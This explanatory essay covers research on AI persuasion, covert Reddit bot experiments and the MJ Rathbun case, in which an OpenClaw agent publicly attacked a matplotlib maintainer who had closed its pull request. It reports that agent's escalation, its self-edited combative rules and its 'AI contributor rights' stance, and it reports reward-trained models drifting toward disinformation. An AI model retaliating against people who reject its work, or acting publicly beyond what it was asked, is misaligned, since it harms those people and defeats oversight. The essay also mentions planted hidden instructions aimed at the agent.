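The university first defended the research. In a reply that the moderators published, it wrote that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal, so preventing publication would be disproportionate. It had also given the principal investigator a formal warning. By 30 April, after Reddit had threatened legal action, the university was telling reporters that the researchers had decided not to publish.

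In early May, the researchers issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology". They promised not to repeat the experiment and offered to help the forum prevent similar ones, according to Alabama Public Radio's *A controversial experiment on Reddit reveals the persuasive powers of AI* (2025). MacGregor thought they meant well and were right about the dangers of AI, but had studied those dangers in the wrong way.

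The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that none of its researchers or students were working on the project while it ran. It concluded that the researchers, not the university, were responsible. It also announced an internal investigation and a stricter ethics review that would involve online communities before experiments start. The university doesn't seem to have published the investigation's result, and it is unclear what became of Reddit's legal demands.

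Reddit suspended the accounts and improved its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. It also did more to verify that users are human. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* asks why, if Reddit could detect the accounts during the experiment, it banned them only after volunteer moderators had complained.

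Nobody seems to have measured whether the forum changed. The posts are public, so researchers could count how often users accused one another of being bots before and after 26 April, and check whether users gave fewer deltas afterwards to commenters who cited personal experience. They would need to compare the forum with similar ones, because suspicion of AI was also growing elsewhere in 2025.

Covert experiments on Reddit continued after the scandal. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), automated accounts, some of them posing as human, gave awards to users. The researchers planned to tell people afterwards through a public post. An unexpected award is much less likely to upset anyone than an invented story of abuse, but the recipients, like the users of r/changemyview, hadn't consented to the experiment.

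## Whether provoking people helps to persuade them

In the Reddit experiment, researchers wanted their bots to change people's minds. @arguetron succeeded whenever it kept an angry stranger replying. A message that helps with one of these goals may hinder the other. An insult that draws twenty furious replies suits an operator who wants attention, even if everyone who replied is now surer of their own opinion.

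Several very large experiments have tested how AI persuades people. Nearly all of their bots were civil, so there is much less evidence about provocation.

### What persuades people in a chat

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, a short conversation moved people's preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris by two or three points on a 100-point scale. About a third of that shift remained more than a month later.

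Afterwards, two language models rated how much each bot had used more than two dozen strategies, including politeness, evidence, name-calling and stirring up anger. Bots that were polite, factual and personal tended to persuade more, while negativity and anger showed no such link. This part of the study is only correlational, as a referee pointed out in the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.

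The analysis by Lin and colleagues is also a weak test of anger. The bots had instructions to be positive and respectful, so there can't have been many angry conversations. Lin and colleagues left one strategy, answering objections, out of the analysis because bots use it more with people who object. Bots may likewise write more warmly to people who are already giving way, which would make politeness look more persuasive than it is.

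The evidence on facts is better because the researchers randomly told some bots to avoid them. In Canada, a bot that used facts raised the share of people who would vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, by 7.2 points, compared with 2.5 points for a bot that avoided them. But avoiding facts did not significantly change vote choice for his Liberal rival or for either Polish candidate.

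The polite bots also affected people who already agreed with them. The pro-Trump bot raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points, and the pro-Harris bot raised Harris supporters' by 2.4 points. No one tested an angrier bot, which might have done better or worse.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared eight randomly assigned persuasion strategies in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), a study of 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A bot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points out of 100, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Bots told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

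The extra claims were often wrong. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under the other instructions. But the errors themselves don't seem to have helped persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

A second series of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled humans. It covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. Most of the experiments were about British policies, and those conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how much further the AI moved people's opinions than each of its rivals did.

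| Rival | AI's lead, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 8.2 |
| The best tenth of players in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 4.2 |

The last row shows that holding someone's attention doesn't necessarily change their mind. The limited AI wrote about 55 words every 92 seconds, while the ordinary AI wrote almost 300 words at once. People talked to both for about the same number of turns (6.4 and 6.5), but the limited AI was much less persuasive. It was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, whose conversations lasted only 4.7 turns. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the ordinary AI, which probably explains most of the difference in persuasiveness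 between the two AIs.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Does rudeness make a bot less persuasive?

In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) tested whether tone matters by deliberately varying a bot's tone in two experiments with 1,035 Americans. They asked participants about four issues, including gun regulation and aid to Ukraine, and had the bot argue against each person's most extreme view. All participants knew that the bot was an AI.

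One version of the bot was firm and direct, and avoided phrases that acknowledge the other side. Another showed conversational receptiveness, meaning it hedged, acknowledged the other person's points and didn't flatly contradict them. It also practised active listening, for example by asking questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

The blunt bot and the listening bot made people's views less extreme by almost the same amount, 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations respectively, relative to the control group. Compared with the blunt bot, the listening bot left people feeling warmer towards humans who disagreed with them, readier to admit the limits of their own knowledge, and more willing to talk to an opponent again.

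Much of that difference in warmth may come from harm done by the blunt bot. The first experiment also had a bot that was receptive but didn't practise active listening. People who talked to it felt almost exactly as warm towards opponents as people who had the firefighter chat, but 0.55 standard deviations warmer than people who talked to the blunt bot. This suggests that the blunt bot persuaded people on the issue but also made them like the other side less.

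The blunt bot wasn't insulting, though. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) tested provocation more closely in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*. They asked 3,340 party supporters in the US and Britain to write a political position that mattered to them, as if posting on social media. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument that was respectful or disrespectful, used evidence or emotion, and was or wasn't open to compromise. Some versions also named the participant's party.

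People replied more rudely to rude counterarguments. A respectful tone raised the chance of a high-quality reply by nine percentage points, evidence by six, and openness to compromise by five. A high-quality reply was a civil one that gave reasons or was open to compromise. Rudeness also made people think the writer argued badly and knew less about politics, whatever the argument was.

But neither tone nor evidence affected how strongly people held their positions or how certain they were. Rude counterarguments did no detectably worse than polite ones, but everybody received some counterargument, so this doesn't mean that arguments never work. People had also chosen the issue they cared about most, so their views were probably hard to change.

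In both experiments, tone changed how people felt about their opponents and how they answered, but not where they stood on the issue. Provocation didn't help to persuade people, and the evidence that it hurts persuasion is weaker than one might expect. It could still do harm over a longer exchange, since an insulted person who isn't paid to stay, as these participants were, may leave before the bot has made its case.

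### Does arguing back protect people's opinions?

A provoked person usually defends their position, and Tomaino and Jung found that people who argue back are harder to persuade. If this were always true, a bot operator who wanted to persuade people should avoid starting arguments.

*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that provoking people helps to persuade them. The study examined perspective-taking, the effort to see an issue as the other side sees it. Of the 527 American participants, 469 argued with a chatbot and 58 wrote an essay alone. Some defended their own view and others played devil's advocate. The chatbot treated the exchange either as a debate to win or as a discussion in search of common ground.

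People who defended their own view against the chatbot moved towards the other side more than those who defended it in an essay (by 0.43 standard deviations), and more than those who played devil's advocate against the chatbot (by 0.20). Defending an opinion evidently doesn't stop people from changing it if they also have to read good objections. But the essay groups were very small, so the comparison with them is uncertain.

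An adversarial style did no clear harm to people defending their own view. The gap between how they rated people who agreed with them and people who didn't shrank by 0.34 standard deviations after a debate and 0.27 after a discussion, but the difference between the two styles wasn't significant. The friendlier style worked better for people playing devil's advocate. Their ability to see other people's points of view also rose slightly in the two weeks after the first session, though Zhu and colleagues hadn't planned to test this and treat it as a lead for future work.

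A bot's operator may not need to draw people into an argument to persuade them. In *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, Petrova (2026) describes experiments with nearly 3,700 Americans in which Lisa Argyle of Brigham Young University and her colleagues compared a single AI-written message with a six-turn debate. Both moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and neither did clearly better. People's respect for their opponents hardly changed, except in one set of chats where the bot had argued for tolerance. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) also found that a chatbot was no better than a fixed text at moderating views, although people enjoyed the chatbot more.

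In the British experiments of 2025, by contrast, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The number of claims may explain the difference. Argyle's team checked that every version contained the same facts and arguments, whereas a bot in an ordinary conversation can add new ones. If so, long exchanges persuade people through the information they contain, and forty turns of insults would not persuade anyone.

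### What a bot might learn from getting replies

Provocation makes more sense for an operator who wants a reaction. On Twitter, negative posts tend to spread slightly further than positive ones, and people post a little more outrage after others reward it. Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues cite research in which posts about political opponents drew more anger and engagement than posts about the writer's own side. Their own experiment can't show whether rudeness attracts replies, because they asked everybody to reply. About half of the participants clicked a link to read more about the issue, regardless of the counterargument's tone.

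A bot can learn what gets a reaction without anybody telling it to be rude. One common method is to have a language model write several replies, predict how well each would do, and send the one with the best prediction. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work for a bot arguing with Marta, the shopkeeper, about closing her street to cars.

| Draft reply | Chance that Marta answers | Expected change in her opinion, out of 100 |
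|---|---|---|
| Is sorry about the bankrupt shops and asks what would help with deliveries | 35% | 2 points |
| Gives five figures on sales in other car-free streets | 20% | 4 points |
| Says that she only cares about her own parking space | 60% | 0 points |

The bot sends the third draft if the operator rewards it for getting replies, and the second if the operator rewards it for changing people's opinions. Training the model on the drafts it has sent would make similar drafts more common, so two copies of the same model trained under different rewards could end up writing in very different tones.

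In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would most change someone's mind, then had it choose each of a bot's replies from at least 12 candidates. This made bots built on openly available language models 2.3 points more persuasive. They also made about one more claim per conversation, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

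That bot learned to supply more information, not to be courteous. Tone has had so little effect on people's positions that rewarding a bot only for changing them would do little to make it kind or rude. Courtesy should help when people are free to leave, because a bot can't give more information to someone who has blocked it. An operator could also reward the bot for how warmly people feel about their opponents afterwards, and the listening style should then work best.

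The idea that a bot rewarded for replies would learn to provoke people is an inference. The closest test is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained two small language models to write social media posts about news stories. Another language model played twenty users who chose between pairs of posts, and the researchers trained each model on the posts they chose.

Both models became more popular with the simulated users. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% in one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in the other, so the paper's headline figure of 188.6% more disinformation applies only to the first. Posts that encouraged harmful behaviour became slightly more common in both. El and Zou didn't measure hostility in the posts, and choosing a post is different from replying to it angrily.

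In a parallel task, the same models wrote campaign messages to win simulated votes, and populist rhetoric rose from 27% to 30% of messages in one model and from 23% to 25% in the other. One trained model wrote of the "radical progressive left's assault on our constitution". This counts against the idea that rewarding agreement produces courtesy, because the models were rewarded for winning support and their messages became slightly more inflammatory. However, the voters were simulated, and El and Zou used real people only to test sales pitches.

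Training a language model on comments that people like can also make it write more intensely. In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025), a model trained on the most liked comments scored 7.25 on an estimate of engagement, while one trained on random comments scored 2.20. The first model's comments had more detail and stronger rhetoric. But likes mostly show approval, so a bot rewarded for them might learn to please its own side rather than anger the other.

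A bot may become more extreme even without such a reward. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) gave small models political personas and found that they produced more extreme content when they had to answer counterarguments. An operator who lets a mildly partisan bot argue could therefore end up with more extreme content than intended.

### From a private chat to an audience

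Almost all the evidence on persuasion comes from private chats with people who had agreed to take part. Participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. Someone willing to spend ten minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than someone who meets one during a quarrel.

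People who change their minds in a private chat only have to move a slider on a screen, and nobody they know sees it. In a public thread, Marta would have to concede in front of her customers and the neighbours she has been arguing with all week. She might keep defending her position to save face, even if the bot's figures had made her doubt it.

Some research suggests that privacy is part of why chatbots work. Zhu and colleagues cite evidence that people worry less about being judged when they talk to one. Kim, Dennis and Smith, in *Conversational Agents Powered by Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Understanding*, found that people felt better about the opposing side after asking an AI about things they would have been uncomfortable discussing with a person. People who argue with a bot in a public thread don't have that privacy.

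Audiences don't always punish concessions. On r/changemyview, for example, users publicly award "deltas" to commenters who persuade them. Someone who refuses to concede in public may still think differently a week later, so researchers would need both the thread and private ratings to see the quarrel and any later change of mind.

Other people can also interrupt a public argument. In an experiment with 2,144 Americans, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. On social media, anyone can post such a warning under the bot's first message. Most of the effect remained in the experiment, but nobody else joined the conversation after the warning.

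The length of a public post may matter even more. A 280-character tweet holds about 50 words, close to the word limit that eliminated the AI's lead over the coached debaters. On a platform with short posts, a bot may therefore be no more persuasive than a skilled human, though it can argue with thousands of people at once. Reddit allows long comments, so this constraint wouldn't apply there.

To test whether insults bring more replies, and whether the people who reply change their opinions less, researchers could give people the same arguments in a polite or an insulting version, either privately or in a thread that others are reading. They would have to let people ignore the bot, then ask for their opinions in private some weeks later. None of the experiments described here did this.

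They also measured only the person in the conversation, while an operator in a public thread may care more about the people reading it. A rude bot might fail to persuade Marta but still please people who already wanted the street closed. Their likes wouldn't show that it had persuaded anybody, since people can think well of a message without changing their opinion, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* points out. For persuasion, the undecided readers matter. If they judge a rude writer as harshly as people did in the counterargument experiment, they will think the bot argues badly and knows little. In that experiment, though, such judgements didn't change anyone's position.

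## Language-model agents that join public disputes openly

The bots in the persuasion experiments did nothing except reply to one person. Some newer language-model agents can also research a person who has opposed them and publish an article about that person, without hiding that they are machines. In the best-documented case, from February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun publicly attacked a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code.

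### The quarrel over matplotlib

Matplotlib is a popular library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Volunteers maintain it on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or closes.

One maintainer, the engineer Scott Shambaugh, had noticed that part of the code could run faster and listed the improvement as a task for beginners. In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that writing up the task took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers reserve such tasks for teaching newcomers.

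MJ Rathbun took up the task on 10 February. According to the agent's own blog post, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), it first replaced all 52 uses of a slow function across 20 files, and the automated tests failed almost immediately. It then limited the change to three places where the replacement was safe, and measured a 36% time saving. Shambaugh saw from the account's website that it belonged to an AI agent. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, so he closed the pull request, commenting that the task was for human contributors.

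The agent listed what it did next in a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026):

1. It searched GitHub for Shambaugh's earlier work and found at least seven performance improvements that the project had accepted.
2. It compared one of them, a 25% speedup, with its own 36% and called the difference hypocrisy.
3. It published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of gatekeeping and, as Willison (2026) notes, of prejudice.
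4. It linked to the post in a comment on the closed pull request.

*Two Hours of War* appeared on 11 February, the same day as the attack, which it called a "counterattack". It drew lessons such as "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent also planned to watch for a response from Shambaugh and collect future incidents as evidence for "AI contributor rights".

Shambaugh replied calmly under the pull request. He explained why the project reserved some tasks for newcomers, called the public accusation wholly inappropriate, and suggested that the agent should have asked for an explanation first. He added that personal attacks like these would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off on imposing one.

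The agent then posted an apology, also dated 11 February, which Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026) preserves. It wrote that it had "crossed a line" and that its response had been "personal and unfair". It accepted that maintainers set limits because of review work, community goals and trust, and said it should have asked for clarification. It probably took these points from Shambaugh's earlier reply, which had made them too. It left the original attack online.

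This was escalation in the strict sense, and nearly all of it came from the agent, which went from a code proposal to a personal attack after one short refusal. The person stayed polite. In the MGonz exchange, by contrast, the man from Drake grew angrier while the program sent much the same insults throughout.

### What made the attack possible

MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to a computer's files, programs and online accounts. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes, or every hour with some types of account, and prompts it to check whether anything needs attention, whereas an ordinary chatbot waits for someone to type a message. MJ Rathbun's operator had also told it to set its own reminders to look for mentions on GitHub, open pull requests and respond to comments. The agent could therefore answer Shambaugh's refusal without anyone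 reading the refusal first.

The agent could also do its own research. The commands in its second post look up Shambaugh's profile and list his contributions to matplotlib. An angry person could run the same searches but would have to care enough to spend an evening on them, while for the agent they were one more step in a job it was already doing.

The agent also had a blog where it could attack someone without a human approving the post first. Its operator had told it to set up a website and blog often about its work, because reading the blog was an easier way to monitor the agent than getting messages from it.

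OpenClaw agents start each session without memories of earlier ones, so the software gives the model a text file called SOUL.md that describes who it is and how it should behave. The agent can edit this file. Shambaugh published MJ Rathbun's version, which the operator had shared, and was struck by how ordinary it was. One of its rules was "Don't be an asshole," and it contained none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training.

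Much of the file closely matches a ready-made prompt in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*. Users who find their agent bland can paste the prompt into a chat with it, and the agent then rewrites its own file.

| Instruction in MJ Rathbun's file | In OpenClaw's ready-made prompt? |
|---|---|
| Commit to an opinion instead of hedging | Yes, almost word for word |
| Call things out, with "charm over cruelty" | Yes, almost word for word |
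| Swear when it fits | Yes, almost word for word |
| You are a "scientific programming God" | No |
| Don't stand down when you're right, or let humans or AI bully you | No |
| Champion free speech | No |

The guide contained this prompt by May 2026, but the prompt may have been added after the quarrel. Still, the wording of one line suggests that MJ Rathbun's file came from the prompt. The prompt includes an instruction to speak up if the user is about to do something dumb. The file has "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", as if the agent had rewritten the instruction in the first person.

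The ready-made prompt also tells the agent to delete any rule that could appear in an employee handbook, which may be how MJ Rathbun's file lost a safeguard. By July 2026, the default file, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, told agents to ask before acting externally when in doubt, a rule that could easily appear in such a handbook. MJ Rathbun's file has no section on boundaries. The default already had one in February, according to ClawDocs' *SOUL.md Guide*, although its wording may have been different then.

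The operator also discouraged questions. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond and not to ask. Even an agent with the default file might have learned from such messages not to check first.

By November 2026, OpenClaw had changed its default to require agents to check before taking public actions that nobody had asked for. That rule might not have stopped MJ Rathbun, because its operator had asked for frequent blog posts and replies on GitHub. To protect Shambaugh, a rule would have had to cover what the agent wrote about people, whether or not anyone had asked it to write.

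### How much did the agent decide for itself?

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. They described the agent as a kind of social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. They said that when the agent reported negative feedback, they only told it to act more professionally. They apologised to Shambaugh if the experiment had "personally harmed" him, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

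One sentence in the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The sentences on either side are denials, so the operator probably left out "not". That omission would reverse part of the only testimony from the one person who knows what happened.

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave his own odds for each.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds |
|---|---|
| The agent attacked him without instructions or approval | 75% |
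| The operator told the agent to attack, or saw the attack coming and approved it | 20% |
| A person posed as an agent, or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% |

These figures are the informed judgement of one person, Shambaugh, who was also the agent's target. The low odds he gives the third explanation seem right. He used GitHub's records to show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that it published the attack eight hours into that period. The research and the long posts also appeared too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand, and they contained the kind of invented facts that language models produce.

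The records are much less useful for choosing between the first two explanations, because an operator could type "write a post about this guy" in a few seconds and the agent would then carry on by itself for days. In an interview with Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh accepted that someone could have steered the agent for part of the run.

Other evidence is mixed. A troll would probably not have let the agent apologise within a day, and would more likely have ordered further attacks. But the operator let the agent run for six days after the attack and has remained anonymous. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN an hour or two after the story began to spread, which could have given the operator a financial motive. Shambaugh, however, thinks unrelated opportunists were behind it.

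The agent wrote in a GitHub comment that its operator didn't tell it to stop wasting effort on arguments until after the matplotlib quarrel, which agrees with the operator's story. But it also claimed to have deployed itself. A language model can write a convincing history of its own actions without having any record of them, so the comment is weak evidence without logs.

The operator deleted the machine that the agent ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, so the logs are probably gone. The operator's messages to the agent would have shown whether anyone ordered the attack, and earlier versions of SOUL.md would have shown who wrote its most combative lines.

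A person seems to have written some of those lines, since a language model would be unlikely to write "Your a scientific programming God!" or misspell "amendment". The operator claimed not to know when the lines about free speech and not standing down were added to the file. The paragraph about not standing down is the only one in the published file with curly apostrophes. Shambaugh treats curly apostrophes in the operator's statement as a sign that someone wrote it in a word processor, so a person may have pasted in this paragraph too. This is weak evidence, because an agent can also copy text from a web page.

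Knowing who wrote each line wouldn't tell us whether the file caused the attack. Shambaugh finds it easy to see how an agent with these instructions would write such a post. He may be right, but once the attack has happened, a reason in the file is easy to find. Researchers could test this by running a thousand copies of the agent with the combative lines and a thousand without them, and having a simulated maintainer close each copy's pull request. If 300 of the first group and two of the second published attacks, the lines would clearly matter. If the figures were three and two, the attack would look more like a rare accident that could happen with almost any file.

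### How people reacted to the agent

Shambaugh knew that a machine had probably written the attack, and this seems to have made it less upsetting. He told Weiss that he was never afraid, because he didn't think an unhinged person was behind the rant. It bothered him more that other people might believe it. His reaction fits the ultimatum-game finding that people get less angry at computers. But he also follows AI closely and has a maintainer's thick skin, and he expects other targets to be less prepared.

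He doesn't consider the post libellous. He thinks its false claims weren't seriously damaging, and that some of the damaging claims would have been fair if the author had been a person he had rejected for belonging to a group. The post's force came from real cases of discrimination.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to the agent's blog rather than to his own post or the full GitHub discussion. He concluded that the agent had already persuaded many people.

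The estimate can't support that conclusion. It is Shambaugh's informal impression of the comments he happened to see in the first few days of the affair. People who comment may differ from those who only read, and one person can post many comments. Many programmers also believed that projects should judge code only on its merits long before this agent repeated the idea, so their support doesn't show that the agent changed their minds. The Decoder later reported the figure as a quarter of the people who had commented, which is a stronger claim than Shambaugh made.

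The link between support and what people had read may exist because the agent's post persuaded readers who saw only one side. Or people who already sympathised with the agent may have been the ones who shared its blog. To find out which, researchers could randomly assign people to read the agent's post, Shambaugh's post or the whole discussion, and then ask whom they support.

The agent's best argument was that a 36% speedup is worth the same whoever writes the code. Shambaugh answered that the task existed to teach a beginner, and that an agent that starts each session afresh gains nothing from the lesson. The maintainers later decided that the speedup varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone. One reader commented that the way the rejection was handled would have annoyed a human contributor too, and that rejecting the code on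 technical grounds would have avoided the quarrel. That may be true, but a maintainer can't be expected to choose his reasons based on what might provoke an agent.

Some people tried to sabotage the agent itself. In comments under Shambaugh's third post, two readers reported that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of text that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. One of these readers also reported seeing many attempts to slip the agent hidden instructions, and wrote that the humans scared them most. Angry people can sabotage an agent that reads web pages by planting text on those pages, whereas people who insulted MGonz could only type at it.

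The comments also contain a second, much smaller case. A commenter that identified itself as Ember, an OpenClaw agent whose human had posted its comment, took Shambaugh's side at length. One reader replied that nobody was reading its "AI generated slop", and another answered that he had read it and found some value in it. They argued about whether the comment deserved attention, and neither addressed what it had said about Shambaugh.

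Under Shambaugh's fourth post, two comments promoted software for controlling agents, and another reader complained that AI agents had written such comments. One of the two commenters protested that there was no proof and accused the reader of defamation. A third person replied that the commenter's text was obviously AI-generated. The quarrel resembles Marta and Pavel's in the invented thread about the street closure, except that here readers can't tell from the denial whether a human wrote the comment, used AI to write it, or wasn't involved at all.

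### Calmer agents on Moltbook

The largest body of evidence from the same month as MJ Rathbun's dispute suggests that language-model agents are not quarrelsome in general. It comes from Moltbook, a social network modelled on Reddit where AI agents post and comment and people are only supposed to watch. For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected the activity of about 148,000 agents there between 27 January and 28 February 2026, including more than a million posts and three million comments.

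The researchers used a language model to label the emotion in posts and comments from Moltbook and Reddit, and to mark those that showed conflict, defined as open antagonism towards another participant. The agents on Moltbook expressed more joy and trust than the people on Reddit, and less anger. Conflict was about equally common in both groups' posts, but people were markedly more hostile than agents in the comments. The agents' arguments generally didn't grow nastier in the replies, the way arguments between people often do.

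Most hostile comments on Moltbook received no reply, and the replies that did come were mostly neutral. Feng and colleagues describe this as agents disengaging from hostility, but the agents hardly answered anyone. About 66% of posts received no comments, and the measure of replies to replies was only 0.5%. An agent that ignores an insult may be showing restraint, or it may never have returned to the thread. To tell which, we would need to know whether hostile comments got fewer replies than friendly ones.

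Hostility did spread within some threads. Where the original post was hostile, 13.7% of the comments were too, compared with 3.6% elsewhere. Where an early comment was hostile, the share among later ones rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. The overall average can still be low if few threads begin with a hostile post. For example, if 20 threads in 1,000 did and all the threads were equally long, 3.8% of all comments would be hostile, compared with 3.6% in the other threads. The subject may also explain part of the increase, since a divisive topic can produce both a hostile post and hostile comments without one causing the other.

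The comparison with people has other weaknesses. The researchers tested their labelling method on automated posts about a token-trading scheme, which contain an unmistakable piece of code and are far easier to recognise than sarcasm. These posts made up 57% of all posts on Moltbook, so if the emotion comparison included them, the agents would have seemed less hostile than they were in their real conversations. Moltbook and Reddit users also discuss different topics.

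Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University estimate that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from people posing as bots, though it is unclear whether they wrote the posts themselves or prompted an agent to write them. Either way, the data can't show how agents behave when people leave them alone.

### Why both findings can be true

Average hostility can be low even if a few agents are very hostile. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would attack somebody as MJ Rathbun did. Moltbook would then have had about 15 such agents in its first month. If each directed 20 hostile comments at a single person or agent, those comments would make up about 0.01% of the total, too few to notice when comparing Moltbook's average with Reddit's.

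The situations were also different. Most agents on Moltbook had little at stake in a conversation and could leave one thread for another. MJ Rathbun had a task to finish, and one named person had stopped it because it was an AI agent. It also had instructions not to back down. A test of how agents chat may reveal little about how they act when someone blocks their work.

A study of a single site can miss hostility that an agent publishes elsewhere. MJ Rathbun's comment under the pull request was short, and most of the hostility was in an article on another website. A study that scored only the GitHub discussion would have recorded a mild exchange. *MoltNet* has the same limit because it covers only what agents wrote on Moltbook.

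One result from Moltbook should make us more careful about blaming the personality file. Feng and colleagues compared agents' posts with their profile descriptions, and counted a post as a match if it was more similar to its agent's profile than 95% of random pairings were. Only 5.8% of posts matched, when about 5% would by chance, so the agents' stated interests hardly predicted what they wrote about. But a public profile isn't a SOUL.md file, and the test measured topics rather than temper. Agents that ignore their stated interests may still follow an instruction to push back.

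Agents on Moltbook could also be assertive when others broke local customs. In communities unrelated to trading, the researchers found 886 posts that discussed the flood of token-trading messages. Of these, 305 were complaints, mostly aimed at the spam rather than at a particular agent. MJ Rathbun's operator reported that the agent had also spent some time on Moltbook early on, but there is no record of what it read there or whether this affected it.

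### Grok and other machines that people summon

Grok, the chatbot built into X, usually joins an argument because somebody asks it to, whereas MJ Rathbun entered its quarrel without an invitation from Shambaugh. A user mentions Grok's account in a reply, often to ask whether a post is true, and the answer appears publicly in the thread, where everyone can see that it comes from a machine.

What prompts an agent to post affects who controls the length of the argument. A scheduled agent can return to a dispute days later, as MJ Rathbun planned to do. If a chatbot answers only when someone mentions it, people decide whether it speaks again.

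The person who summons a language-model agent into an argument is rarely neutral. Suppose Marta posts about two particular shops on a street closed to cars, and Pavel asks Grok under her post whether such closures bankrupt shops. Grok replies that most shops on such streets do well. Pavel can now present this as an impartial ruling, although he asked about shops in general and not about Marta's two. She could ask Grok about those two and perhaps get an answer that helps her. They may then start competing over who can phrase the better question.

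Marta has little reason to be angry with the software, but she may well be angry with Pavel for using it against her in front of her customers. The verdict also corrects her in public, which may embarrass her, as Rand suspected the bots' corrections of false news embarrassed people. Unlike in those cases, an opponent asked for the correction.

A user is probably more likely to accept a chatbot's verdict if she thinks the chatbot is fair, as the experiment with warnings about ChatGPT's bias suggests. Grok belongs to Elon Musk, whose politics are well known, so a user who dislikes him has a ready reason to reject an unwelcome answer, and one who admires him may trust Grok too much. When Grok contradicts Musk's side, these reactions may reverse.

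Readers who see only one exchange can't tell how reliable the chatbot is. A useful experiment would take real arguments in which someone has just asked for a verdict and randomly assign each one to receive an answer from a chatbot, the same answer from a human stranger, or no answer. Researchers could then compare how hostile the next ten messages are, and whether people aim that hostility at the source of the answer or at the person who asked for it.

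## What the evidence implies for deploying persuasive agents in public

Grok and MJ Rathbun didn't hide that they were machines, but people who encountered MJ Rathbun couldn't tell who ran it. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with disclosure. Reddit and X also restrict when a bot may contact people, and require operators to register or give their names. Hardly anyone has tested these rules directly, so the evidence for most of them comes from experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

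### Laws and platform rules on disclosure

The European Union has the broadest law, Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain whom it binds. A provider, roughly whoever develops an AI system and offers it under their own name, must design it so that people are clearly informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers outside the EU have the same duty if someone uses their system's output in the EU.

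A deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system for more than private purposes, has a separate duty to disclose that AI wrote a text if the text informs the public about a matter of public interest. This duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Providers must also put a machine-readable mark in generated text. Those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). The mark helps someone during an argument only if the platform detects it and shows them the result.

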